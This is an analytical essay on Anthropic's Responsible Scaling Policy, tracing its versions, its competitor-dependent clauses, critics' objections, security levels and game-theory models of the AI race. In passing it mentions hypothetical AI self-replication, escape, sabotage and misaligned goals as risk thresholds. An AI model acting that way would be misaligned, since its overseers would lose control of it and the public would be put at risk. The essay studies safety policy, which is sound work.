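Anthropic (2023) built version 1.0 of its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for labs handling dangerous organisms. ASL-1 is for models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as an event on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model. It placed Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are not yet useful to an attacker. A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeds at least 50% of the time on tasks that test whether it could survive and copy itself without human help.

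Merely possessing a model can be dangerous, because someone might steal it or it might escape. Anthropic therefore promised to have ASL-3 security before training an ASL-3 model. This security had to make criminals and other non-state attackers unlikely to steal the weights, and states unable to steal them without significant expense. Anthropic would pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could build stronger models but could not yet meet the matching standard. It left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

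The 2.x versions kept this structure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, set four thresholds, two for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and two for AI systems that do AI research and development (R&D).

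| Threshold | What the model can do | What Anthropic must have |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use such weapons | ASL-3 deployment and security standards |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | Probably ASL-4 standards, not yet written |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that it has reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels |
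| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate the rate at which AI improves | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a similar written case |

Anthropic must fully test a new model if it is notably better in risky fields than the last model it fully tested, which Anthropic defined as having at least four times the "effective compute" (roughly, computing power adjusted for better methods). It must repeat the full testing of an existing model after six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic then has to show that the model is unlikely to reach a threshold. If it can't, it must act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Version 2.2 then lets Anthropic rely on interim measures while it prepares the full safeguards, provided that the interim measures reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

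### The clause for reckless competitors

METR saw that such policies could backfire if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones rushed ahead. It suggested an escape clause that would let a developer "in some scenarios" continue scaling without adequate safeguards. A developer could invoke the clause only if it believed that the risk from other developers' continued scaling was unacceptably high and had exhausted every other way of preventing that risk, including intensive campaigning for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, board and state authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe, and keep working with governments on immediate limits for all developers, itself included.

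A pivotal act and METR's clause both respond to a careless rival that is about to build something catastrophic. But a developer following METR's design asks governments to stop everyone, and a project that planned to stop everyone itself would have little reason to ask for that. This is good evidence that METR's design rejects the pivotal act. METR did not explain how a second unsafe developer would reduce the danger from the first.

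Anthropic's own first version of the clause was narrower and, in one respect, closer to the older plan. Williams and Freund quote it in a footnote to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Under it, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and if AI would help in the defence. In that situation, a safety-minded company would use powerful AI against a reckless project. The clause leaves room for a pivotal act but falls well short of a plan for one, because it does not specify who would stop the project or how.

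Anthropic broadened the clause in the second version. The company might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. The new condition was much easier to meet, and the commitment to argue for regulation replaced the earlier reference to a defence that uses AI.

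### The dispute of 2023

Critics objected to the escape clause immediately. Campos (2023), in *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, called it the "white knight clause" and argued that it destroys the commitment, because every company thinks it is the good one. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would all claim that they must stay at the frontier to solve alignment, while Meta and Mistral would claim that they must prevent a few actors from controlling AI. Campos granted that Anthropic had adopted only a weak form of the clause, but the clause's later broadening strengthens his objection.

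His larger complaint was that these policies leave out steps that are standard in other dangerous industries. In those industries, an operator first decides how much risk is tolerable, then searches systematically for what could go wrong, estimates how likely each failure is, and adds protection until the total risk is low enough. US regulators, for example, require nuclear reactor designs to keep the expected frequency of core damage to no more than once in 10,000 years. Capability thresholds are not based on a number like this. If a policy restricts a model that helps most people with a life sciences degree to build a biological weapon, nobody can tell whether a model that helps a tenth of them would be acceptable.

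Campos also reported that forecasters and safety researchers he had asked put the annual chance of extinction from an ASL-3 system at several times above 1%, and as high as 5%. These were informal answers from people around him, so they are weak evidence of the actual risk. They are also hard to refute from experience, because even at a 5% annual risk, a year would usually pass without a catastrophe. He wanted an independent body to choose a panel of forecasters and risk experts to make such estimates properly.

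Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft its RSP and had earlier spent three years at MIRI, defended the policies. He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and should try to get that condition written into RSPs. Companies agree more readily to limits on future models than to immediate ones. Governments could then make the commitments binding, since they can fairly easily deal with a reckless minority once most of an industry has accepted a standard. Hubinger wanted developers of models that might be able to take over the world to show that they understood a model's inner workings well enough to rule out deception, and he wanted scaling to stop if nobody could.

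This plan relies on tests that reveal what a model can do, and Hubinger claimed that careful testers could already make them reliable. A critic answered that new ways of getting more out of an existing model arrive unpredictably. Hubinger conceded that he had overstated his claim, but he thought the effect was modest because prompting a model to reason step by step did little for most tasks. Developers have since gained a great deal from that technique, so the critic was closer to the truth. Another reader objected that a company that decides for itself when to end a pause faces the same competitive pressure that made it scale.

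In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) estimated that very good responsible scaling policies (RSPs), implemented effectively, might cut the risk tenfold, because clear signs of dangerous abilities would probably appear before a catastrophe. He put the chance that the ASL-3 threshold would trigger in time at well over 90%. But he thought it fair to complain that companies causing a 1% risk of extinction are not being "responsible". He preferred regulation to voluntary promises and thought that a lasting, enforced global pause that also covered hardware would reduce the risk further. He supported RSPs partly because he expected them to make regulation easier.

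A reader replying to *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* called the tenfold figure "wild", arguing that much of the variation in outcomes comes from how difficult the underlying problem is. A policy can reduce the total risk tenfold only if the cases it fails to prevent account for at most a tenth of that risk. If a third of the risk lies in cases where alignment is too hard for any safeguard the developers would accept, even a perfectly implemented policy can reduce the risk at most threefold.

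Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR with the idea, supported RSPs as a compromise, since people who disagreed about the size of the risk might still agree that certain test results would justify stopping. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at somewhere between 10% and 90% if AI developed on roughly its current course, and wrote that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him. He was much less sure about a partial pause. A temporary ban on large training runs, for instance, might leave companies free to improve hardware and algorithms, and progress after the ban could be extraordinarily fast.

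One commenter replied that this approach puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, because developers may continue until somebody finds clear evidence of danger. Anthropic's later rule for uncertain cases partly addresses this objection. The same commenter feared that governments would adopt a weak industry standard when they might have accepted a stronger one. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union later built on the companies' frameworks, as Hubinger and Christiano had hoped. But according to Karnofsky in 2026, nobody had come close to legislation requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions. That outcome fits the fear of a weak standard, but one would also expect it if governments had never been willing to go further.

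### Where the levels came from

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on its policy. He later explained that the original goals came from abstract views about which safeguards would make the risk from a given threat low, not from an estimate of what a company could achieve. He had expected companies to object to anything impossible, and thought it useful to agree on what would be desirable even if some of it looked unachievable.

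Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a similar account of the earlier versions, which committed the company to reducing the absolute risk of its models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. This was explicit in version 1.0, where Anthropic measured a model's danger against a baseline that excluded other advanced AI systems, so it could not use a rival's dangerous model to justify its own. Anthropic explained in a footnote that it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom. In version 2.2, it claimed that the safeguards were achievable with enough investment and planning, but this claim had little basis for ASL-4, because Anthropic had not yet written that standard.

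It is unclear whether these standards were inherited from the pivotal-act plan without a new derivation. Some are similar in content. Yudkowsky's adequate project in 2017 had to be secure enough that a major government would need a nonroutine effort to steal its code unnoticed, and version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required that a state be unable to steal an ASL-3 model without significant expense. Hubinger, who had spent years at MIRI, could have brought the standard to Anthropic, but his career alone doesn't show that he did, and Anthropic named Christiano and METR as its sources.

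Anthropic based its demand for security on a terrible but limited harm, the use of a stolen model to make weapons, and asked for more security only as the possible harm grew. It therefore reached the ASL-3 standard through new reasoning rather than inheriting it.

The promise to keep one's own risk low whatever others do is harder to justify. In the 2017 plan, such a promise would secure the outcome, because the leading project would then stop everyone else. With several developers and no pivotal act, a rival could still cause the catastrophe even if Anthropic kept its promise perfectly, so this form of commitment fits the old plan better than the new situation. It can also be justified by the ordinary moral view that other people's recklessness does not excuse your own. Another justification is that Anthropic meant its policy as a model for rules that would apply to everyone, and such rules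 have to state what each developer must do. This second justification works only if governments or other companies adopt the rules.

### ASL-3 in practice

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because, according to Karnofsky, it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. That was sufficient under its own rule, although it had not found that its model was dangerous. More than nine months later, after considerable work that included a randomised controlled trial, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

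Karnofsky considers protection against jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get past a model's restrictions, a partial success. He believes that without something like the RSP, Anthropic would not have made its protections as robust for the weapons-related uses it was targeting. Researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect dangerous requests and answers, largely because the policy required strong protection. Engineers had to run the filters cheaply inside the company's products, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners who offered the models on their own platforms had to use the same filters. The company appointed a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose staff could pursue one stated goal across departments with very different priorities.

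Anthropic also wrote a report explaining why it believed it met the standard. Employees who later wanted to relax a filter often remarked that they would have to justify the change in the next edition. Karnofsky helped run the programme he describes, and he is unsure whether this protection was worth the effort. But he is critical of much of the rest, so his account is still decent evidence that a published threshold can change what a company does.

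The effects on security were more mixed. Anthropic hired and built security capacity faster than it otherwise would have. It concentrated on controls that limit how quickly data can leave its systems, since a thief must copy a very large file to steal a model's weights. Karnofsky thought these controls were a reasonable bet, but he worried that the emphasis on weights had drawn attention away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would protect the company against a wider range of attacks.

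Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some believed it had to stop even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought such people were outside its scope. Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, 2025, excluded some insiders from the attackers the standard had to stop. Anthropic activated the protections the same month. Karnofsky thinks the company probably met the weaker requirement even without its new controls on outgoing data, so the choice between the two readings largely determined whether the standard was demanding. Anthropic may only have been clarifying a vague text, but a company that can settle such a question just as the standard comes into force has considerable power over whether it passes.

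### Security against states

People at Anthropic generally understood the next level, ASL-4, to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would cross the corresponding thresholds within two years.

RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five security levels for model weights according to the attackers each should withstand:

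| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic hackers |
| SL3 | Organised cybercriminals and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Operations to which those states give top priority |

RAND's security levels (SLs) do not always match Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) number for number, but Williams and Freund treat the old ASL-4 security standard as equivalent to SL4. RAND judged that SL5 "is currently not possible" and that a company would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. Yudkowsky's 2017 demand corresponds roughly to SL4.

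Karnofsky saw no plausible way for Anthropic to become that secure within two years while still developing AI quickly. It would have to pause, potentially for years, or restrict its models so severely that the effect would be similar. He did not think Anthropic should do either while less careful companies continued. He also noticed that the urgency behind the work on ASL-3 had disappeared. Staff could gamble on long shots, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. He concluded that a target motivates people best when it is ambitious but within reach.

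That is a sensible lesson about managing a company, but it changes the standard's purpose. Security that would keep states out is just as necessary even if a company can't reach it in two years. If the original reasoning about the threat was right, the difficulty of ASL-4 is evidence that the company is approaching a danger it can't control, and METR's design called for a pause in that situation.

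### The grey zone

The threat of a pause also affected how Anthropic judged its own models. A finding that a model had crossed CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 would have been extremely damaging to the company. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but outsiders have little way to check. The rule that uncertainty counts against the model offers some protection, but the people under pressure also decide when the uncertainty is too large.

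Karnofsky's more general diagnosis is a "grey zone" between being unable to show that the risk is low and being able to show that it is high. Suppose a developer starts with a 10% credence that its model would be dangerous in the wrong hands. It runs an expensive study, and the result is twice as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is harmless. The credence rises to

(0.1 × 2) / (0.1 × 2 + 0.9) ≈ 18%.

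If an equally strong result had pointed the other way, the credence would have fallen to about 5%. At either figure, a careful developer could not dismiss the danger and a sceptical government would not be persuaded to halt an industry. Several more studies might not settle the question before the next model is released.

In its design, METR assumed that the evidence would be clearer than this. A developer invoking the escape clause was supposed to warn the authorities of immediate catastrophic risks, but in the grey zone it cannot honestly claim to know that there are any. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for their warnings to have a realistic chance of prompting global action.

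He also expected a company that paused in the grey zone to look deluded, while its rivals found it easier to raise money and recruit staff. Williams and Freund thought a pause would have been a credible signal that the risks were serious, and might have prompted others to act. A pause that sets a company back is more convincing than a warning from a company that carries on. But it might not convince anyone with the power to restrain the other developers, and no frontier company has yet tested this by pausing for long.

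### An acceptable level without a number

Fixed thresholds have a more definite aim than a race to the top. Anthropic wanted to keep the risk of catastrophe from its own models at an acceptable level. It defined "catastrophe" but did not put a number on "acceptable". A reader can follow and dispute each step of its reasoning, from a model that helps with weapons to the need to keep criminals away from the model's weights. But the reasoning also does not show how much risk remains once the safeguards are working, which was Campos's complaint.

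Every developer could meet this standard at once, and it would not loosen just because rivals became more dangerous. Small risks from many developers add up, so whether the standard would be sufficient for a whole industry depends on the missing number. A regulator could set a tolerable total risk and divide it among the developers, but a single company cannot know how large its share should be.

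The design defines failure in advance. A developer breaks its policy if a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready and the developer carries on, and anyone who knows the facts can see this. But the developer runs and interprets the tests, and it can also revise the policy. Version 2.2, for example, changed a requirement shortly before it applied by excluding insiders.

Anthropic's only provision for developers who did not comply was its escape clause, which specified when Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and left the US government to restrain the others. The clause did not help in the more likely case, in which rivals were somewhat less careful and nobody could prove an emergency. Karnofsky began pushing for a revision in February 2025. A year later, in version 3.0, Anthropic dropped its promise to meet its most demanding standards regardless of what its competitors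 did.

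## Standards that depend on what competitors do

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the old promise with commitments that depend partly on other developers. Anthropic described the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one paused to improve its safeguards while the rest went ahead with weak ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

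Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, keeps the same structure. In November the company was considering another update to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*.

### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

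Version 3 has two sets of safeguards for each capability threshold. One is Anthropic's own plan, which it expects to carry out whatever other companies do. The other is what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe reliably low. Anthropic campaigns for the second set, but writes that it cannot commit to following it alone. In version 3.4 they are roughly as follows:

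| What AI systems can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new kinds | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
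| Commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that the systems will not do this |
| Automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams | Research into unprecedented security, central logs of all critical development work, tests for misalignment, and externally reviewed reports | Strong arguments that cover theft by the most capable states, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and dangerous goals in the models themselves |

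Anthropic expects to meet its industry recommendations for the first and third thresholds but does not guarantee it. It makes no such forecast for the second. For the fourth, it writes that it cannot unilaterally guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. Its own plan therefore falls furthest short of its recommendation where the danger is greatest. Version 2.2 required ASL-4 security at this point, but Anthropic now recommends it to the industry and itself promises only research projects that might achieve it.

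Anthropic publishes its goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress. It can change the goals, but says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it missed it. This follows Karnofsky's lesson that people work best towards a target that is ambitious but within reach. Anthropic's own plan therefore depends on what the company thinks it can achieve, while the recommended level depends on the threat.

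The recommended security level also depends on other developers, because they might try to steal model weights. A developer has to protect its weights against the strongest attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Companies and states inside such a regime need not treat one another as potential thieves, so each member would need less protection as more joined.

### When Anthropic promises to wait

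An appendix to the policy lists three situations in which Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors' position. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross the threshold for automating AI research. Under version 3.4, models cross this threshold if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has dramatically accelerated, probably because AI is doing the research. Dramatic acceleration means at least as much progress in one year as Anthropic would otherwise expect in two. For example, if a normal year multiplied effective compute by 9, a year at double speed would multiply it by 81.

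| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
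| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Suppose that Anthropic develops a highly capable model and knows that a rival with weak safeguards will have its own three weeks later. The first commitment does not apply, because the rival will soon catch up. The second does not apply either, because the rival cannot show that the risk is contained. The third concerns rivals with better safeguards, and would not require a delay anyway. Anthropic has therefore not promised to wait here, even if its own safeguards are inadequate.

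In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic writes that "we would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in cases the appendix does not cover. Version 3.0 did not include that sentence. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it had always been free to pause and was only making this clearer. But any company is free to pause without a policy, and outsiders cannot hold Anthropic to a promise to consider pausing.

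If the rival has strong safeguards and Anthropic has weak ones, Anthropic must delay until its safeguards match the rival's. But if a third developer with weak safeguards is also about to reach the threshold, Anthropic no longer has to delay, because the obligation applies only if every competitor that close has strong safeguards. Suppose Anthropic has four rivals and each independently has an 80% chance of being able to make a strong safety argument. The chance that all four can is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

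Version 2.2 treated doubt about a model as a reason for caution, but under the appendix, doubt about competitors can excuse Anthropic from delaying. Anthropic must delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. It promises to use its best judgement, but a company that knows little about its rivals can reasonably conclude that neither delay commitment applies.

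The first commitment is good evidence that Anthropic rejects the pivotal act. A project that meant to stop everyone else would use its lead to do so. Anthropic promises to use its lead to work on safety and to continue development once others are close behind, like the laboratory in the earlier example that used its 18-month lead to pause.

### Justifying a risk by the risks others pose

Anthropic can also use competitors' conduct to justify going ahead, by arguing that its own systems add relatively little to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". It calls this "marginal risk analysis". Version 1.0 ruled out this kind of argument by excluding other advanced AI from the baseline.

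Version 3 allows the argument under conditions. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models, in which it must say when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems such as its own pose a high risk across the industry, and partly relies on marginal risk to justify continuing, it must also report:

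- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how the comparison affected its decision
- what it gains, if anything, by keeping its models in use or developing stronger ones
- what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve these reports. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them too. The trust is a separate body that appoints some of the company's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company.

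These rules discourage Anthropic from using the argument, because it would have to admit publicly that its industry is dangerous. METR's 2023 escape clause required a similar admission, but METR meant it as a last resort. Anthropic can use the argument without an emergency, and its own leaders decide whether the risk is high and how large a role the comparison played.

In August 2026, Anthropic was still defending much of its work on absolute grounds. The misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026), for example, argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. A developer that can make such a case has little need to point to its rivals, so the new rules matter once it can no longer do so.

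### Other companies' clauses

OpenAI added its clause about competitors in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

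Under this clause OpenAI's ordinary standard applies until a rival's actions justify an exception, whereas Anthropic's most demanding standard applies only after its rivals meet a condition. OpenAI's clause is stricter in this respect, but the requirement to stay more protective than the rival sets no fixed minimum. If the rival weakens its safeguards again, OpenAI could weaken its own further and still meet that requirement, limited only by its own judgement about overall risk.

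Google DeepMind's position is closer to Anthropic's. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it described certain safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do much less good if only some developers adopt them. It added that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. Google DeepMind thus acknowledged the collective action problem but didn't specify how many others must act or what it would do in the meantime.

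Meta's "uniquely enable" test disregarded help available elsewhere, so whether a model crossed the threshold depended partly on what competitors had already released. If two companies build equally dangerous models, the first to be released may cross the threshold and the second may not. If every company used this test, one careless release could raise the threshold for all of them.

Anthropic avoids this problem when it measures capabilities. Its threshold for new kinds of weapons is whether a team with the model could do without a world-leading specialist it would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's example of the "otherwise" case is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so a rival's later model doesn't make Anthropic's look less dangerous. Competitors affect only what Anthropic does after it has recognised the danger, so the public can at least learn that a model has crossed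 the threshold.

### How the risks add up

Whether one developer's pause makes the world safer depends on how the others respond. The following figures are illustrative and assume five developers whose chances of causing a catastrophe in a given period are independent.

| Case | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All five pose a 2% risk | 9.6% |
| One stops, and the other four stay at 2% | 7.8% |
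| One stops, and the other four rise to 2.5% | 9.6% |
| One stays at 2% and gets the other four down to 1.5% | 7.7% |
| All five cut their risk to 1% | 4.9% |

If one developer stops, it removes its own 2% risk. That benefit disappears if each remaining developer becomes about a quarter riskier, perhaps because it has gained the careful developer's customers or lost access to its safety research. In a field of two, the remaining developer would have to become almost twice as risky to cancel the benefit, while in a field of ten, the other nine would each have to become only about 11% riskier. Anthropic's argument therefore becomes more plausible as the field grows.

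In the fourth case, a developer that stays for the sake of its influence must persuade the others to cut their risk by about a quarter just to do as much good as it would by leaving. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This suggests that a developer can influence its competitors, but getting them interested in a practice falls far short of cutting their risk by a quarter. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that by competing at the frontier Anthropic also induces others to race towards superintelligence. If so, its presence also raises their risk, and its influence has to make up for that as well.

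Nobody has measured either effect. A developer that uses marginal risk to justify its work therefore has to guess how its rivals would respond, and it has an incentive to guess that they would become more dangerous.

The same arithmetic also shows how the argument can excuse everyone at once. If a developer poses risk *p* and all the others together pose risk *R*, its presence adds

*p*(1 − *R*)

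to the total. In the first case this is 0.02 × (1 − 0.078), or about 1.8 percentage points. Each of the five can truthfully report that it adds less than two points to a risk of almost 10%. Moreover, the more dangerous the others are, the smaller the addition becomes. At *R* = 50%, the same developer adds only one point. A developer that looks only at its own addition will find its work easiest to defend when the world is most dangerous.

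Anthropic's definition partly guards against this, because it covers only risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose. If the other four developers would cut their risk in response to a credible offer from the fifth to do the same, that part of their risk is avoidable, and the fifth should not count it as a reason to continue. In the last case, all five developers halve their risk and almost halve the total, which none of them could do alone.

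### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Holden Karnofsky argued for the new version, saying that a lone pause would achieve little and that Anthropic would do more good by improving its safeguards while still competing. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, Mowshowitz's first post on the change, Karnofsky considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. He also denies that the race between AI companies is a prisoner's dilemma.

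In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both stopped. People who describe the AI race this way conclude that the companies need an enforceable agreement. Other games involve similar choices but have different remedies, and a simple mathematical model shows how the size of the danger can change which game the companies are playing.

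Two developers each decide whether to race or pause. Each one that races adds a probability *p* of a catastrophe that makes everything worthless to both. If both pause, each gets a value of 0.45. If both race and survive, each gets 0.5, because the benefits of AI arrive sooner. If only one races and the world survives, the racer gets 0.6 and the other gets 0.3. These values are invented, but they are enough to produce four different games:

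| Risk added by each racer | Best choice | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 5% | Race, and both prefer a shared race to a shared pause | No dilemma |
| About 5% to 25% | Race, though both would prefer a shared pause | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 25% to 40% | Do whatever the other does | Assurance game |
| Above 40% | Pause, whatever the other does | No dilemma |

At a risk of 15%, for example, a developer whose rival pauses gets 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51 by racing and 0.45 by pausing, so it races. At a risk of 30%, racing gives it 0.42, so it prefers to pause. But if the rival races at the same 30% risk, the developer gets 0.5 × 0.7², or about 0.25, by racing too and 0.21 by pausing alone, so it races.

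Each game needs a different remedy. In the assurance game, inspections and credible promises may be enough, because each side will pause once it trusts the other to do so. Anthropic's second commitment, to match competitors that all have strong safeguards, suits this game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains by breaking the agreement, so the commitment cannot solve the problem unless somebody enforces the agreement. In the top row, neither side wants a pause, so only new evidence or a law would change what the developers do.

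Real developers also disagree about the danger, so they may not think they are playing the same game. A developer that believes *p* is 30% would accept a shared pause, but a rival that believes it is 2% would refuse. Knowing this, the worried developer does better by racing too. This disagreement would make Karnofsky's denial plausible, because in a prisoner's dilemma both sides want the agreement that neither can reach alone. He has written that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him, but the leaders of other companies may not want a pause.

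Amodei doesn't want a complete halt either. He writes in his November 2026 essay that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But he does want to slow down, and would like governments to hold everyone to a slower pace. So even if the companies face no dilemma over a complete halt, they could face one over slowing down, because each would accept a slower pace only if the others did too.

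Denying that there is a prisoner's dilemma does not by itself justify dropping an unconditional promise. In the assurance game, a developer that is sure its rival will pause does best by pausing too, so Anthropic's old promise could have reassured rivals who shared its fears. Rivals would have exploited the promise in a prisoner's dilemma and ignored it in the game in the top row. Which game the companies are in depends largely on what their leaders privately believe, so the case for version 3 relies on a judgement about those beliefs that outsiders can hardly check.

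### The people who relied on the old promise

Mowshowitz objected mainly to the breach of trust. He credited Anthropic with announcing in advance that it would break its earlier commitments, and accepted that undoing a mistaken promise may be right. But he argued that people had relied on these promises when making important decisions, and that breaking them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another later. Some outsiders concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. If so, Anthropic has undermined its own second commitment, which works only if companies believe one another's safety claims.

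Anthropic had called its policy a living document and had changed it before, so nobody could reasonably have expected every detail to stay the same. But someone who joined Anthropic because it had promised not to build dangerous models without adequate safeguards was relying on the policy's main purpose.

Williams and Freund thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. They valued the new reports and roadmaps for their transparency, though both still rely largely on what the company says about itself. Their main worry was that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding comparable countermeasures. They left open whether the update would do more good than harm. The Future of Life Institute later found weaker pause promises at four companies, which is consistent with their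 worry, though the weaker promises may have had other causes.

The argument from honesty does not fully justify giving up the promise. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, which implies that keeping the promise was not yet harmful. Anthropic could also have been honest by keeping the promise and specifying what evidence about competitors would release it from that promise, as OpenAI did in outline. It would then have had to show that the exception applied.

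In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, Mowshowitz described the new version as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can change the text at any time, and its central requirement is a "strong argument" whose strength the company judges. He thought the periodic reports, the roadmap and the need for senior approval were the parts most likely to matter. He also cited the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who argued that if Anthropic does not follow the rules it wants for everyone, at least while it is ahead, its experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed. Anthropic's first commitment formally meets this demand, but only if the company has clear evidence that nobody else will soon catch up. A company with close rivals will rarely have such evidence.

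The dispute resumed in October 2026. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes complaints by Nathan Calvin, who works for the advocacy group Encode, about Anthropic's abandoned unilateral commitments and its heavy spending on computing power and on accelerating AI research. Amodei answered with decisions that had cost the company something, such as aggressive filters against biological misuse, a delay to its Mythos model and the refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepted that these had cost Anthropic a good deal, though he thought circumstances had forced several of them. Amodei's examples are fair evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, but outsiders can't use them to predict when it will do so next, as the old promise was meant to let them do.

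### The threshold and the pauses of 2026

In November Anthropic concluded that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR had examined the company's internal data and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning.

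Five days later Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

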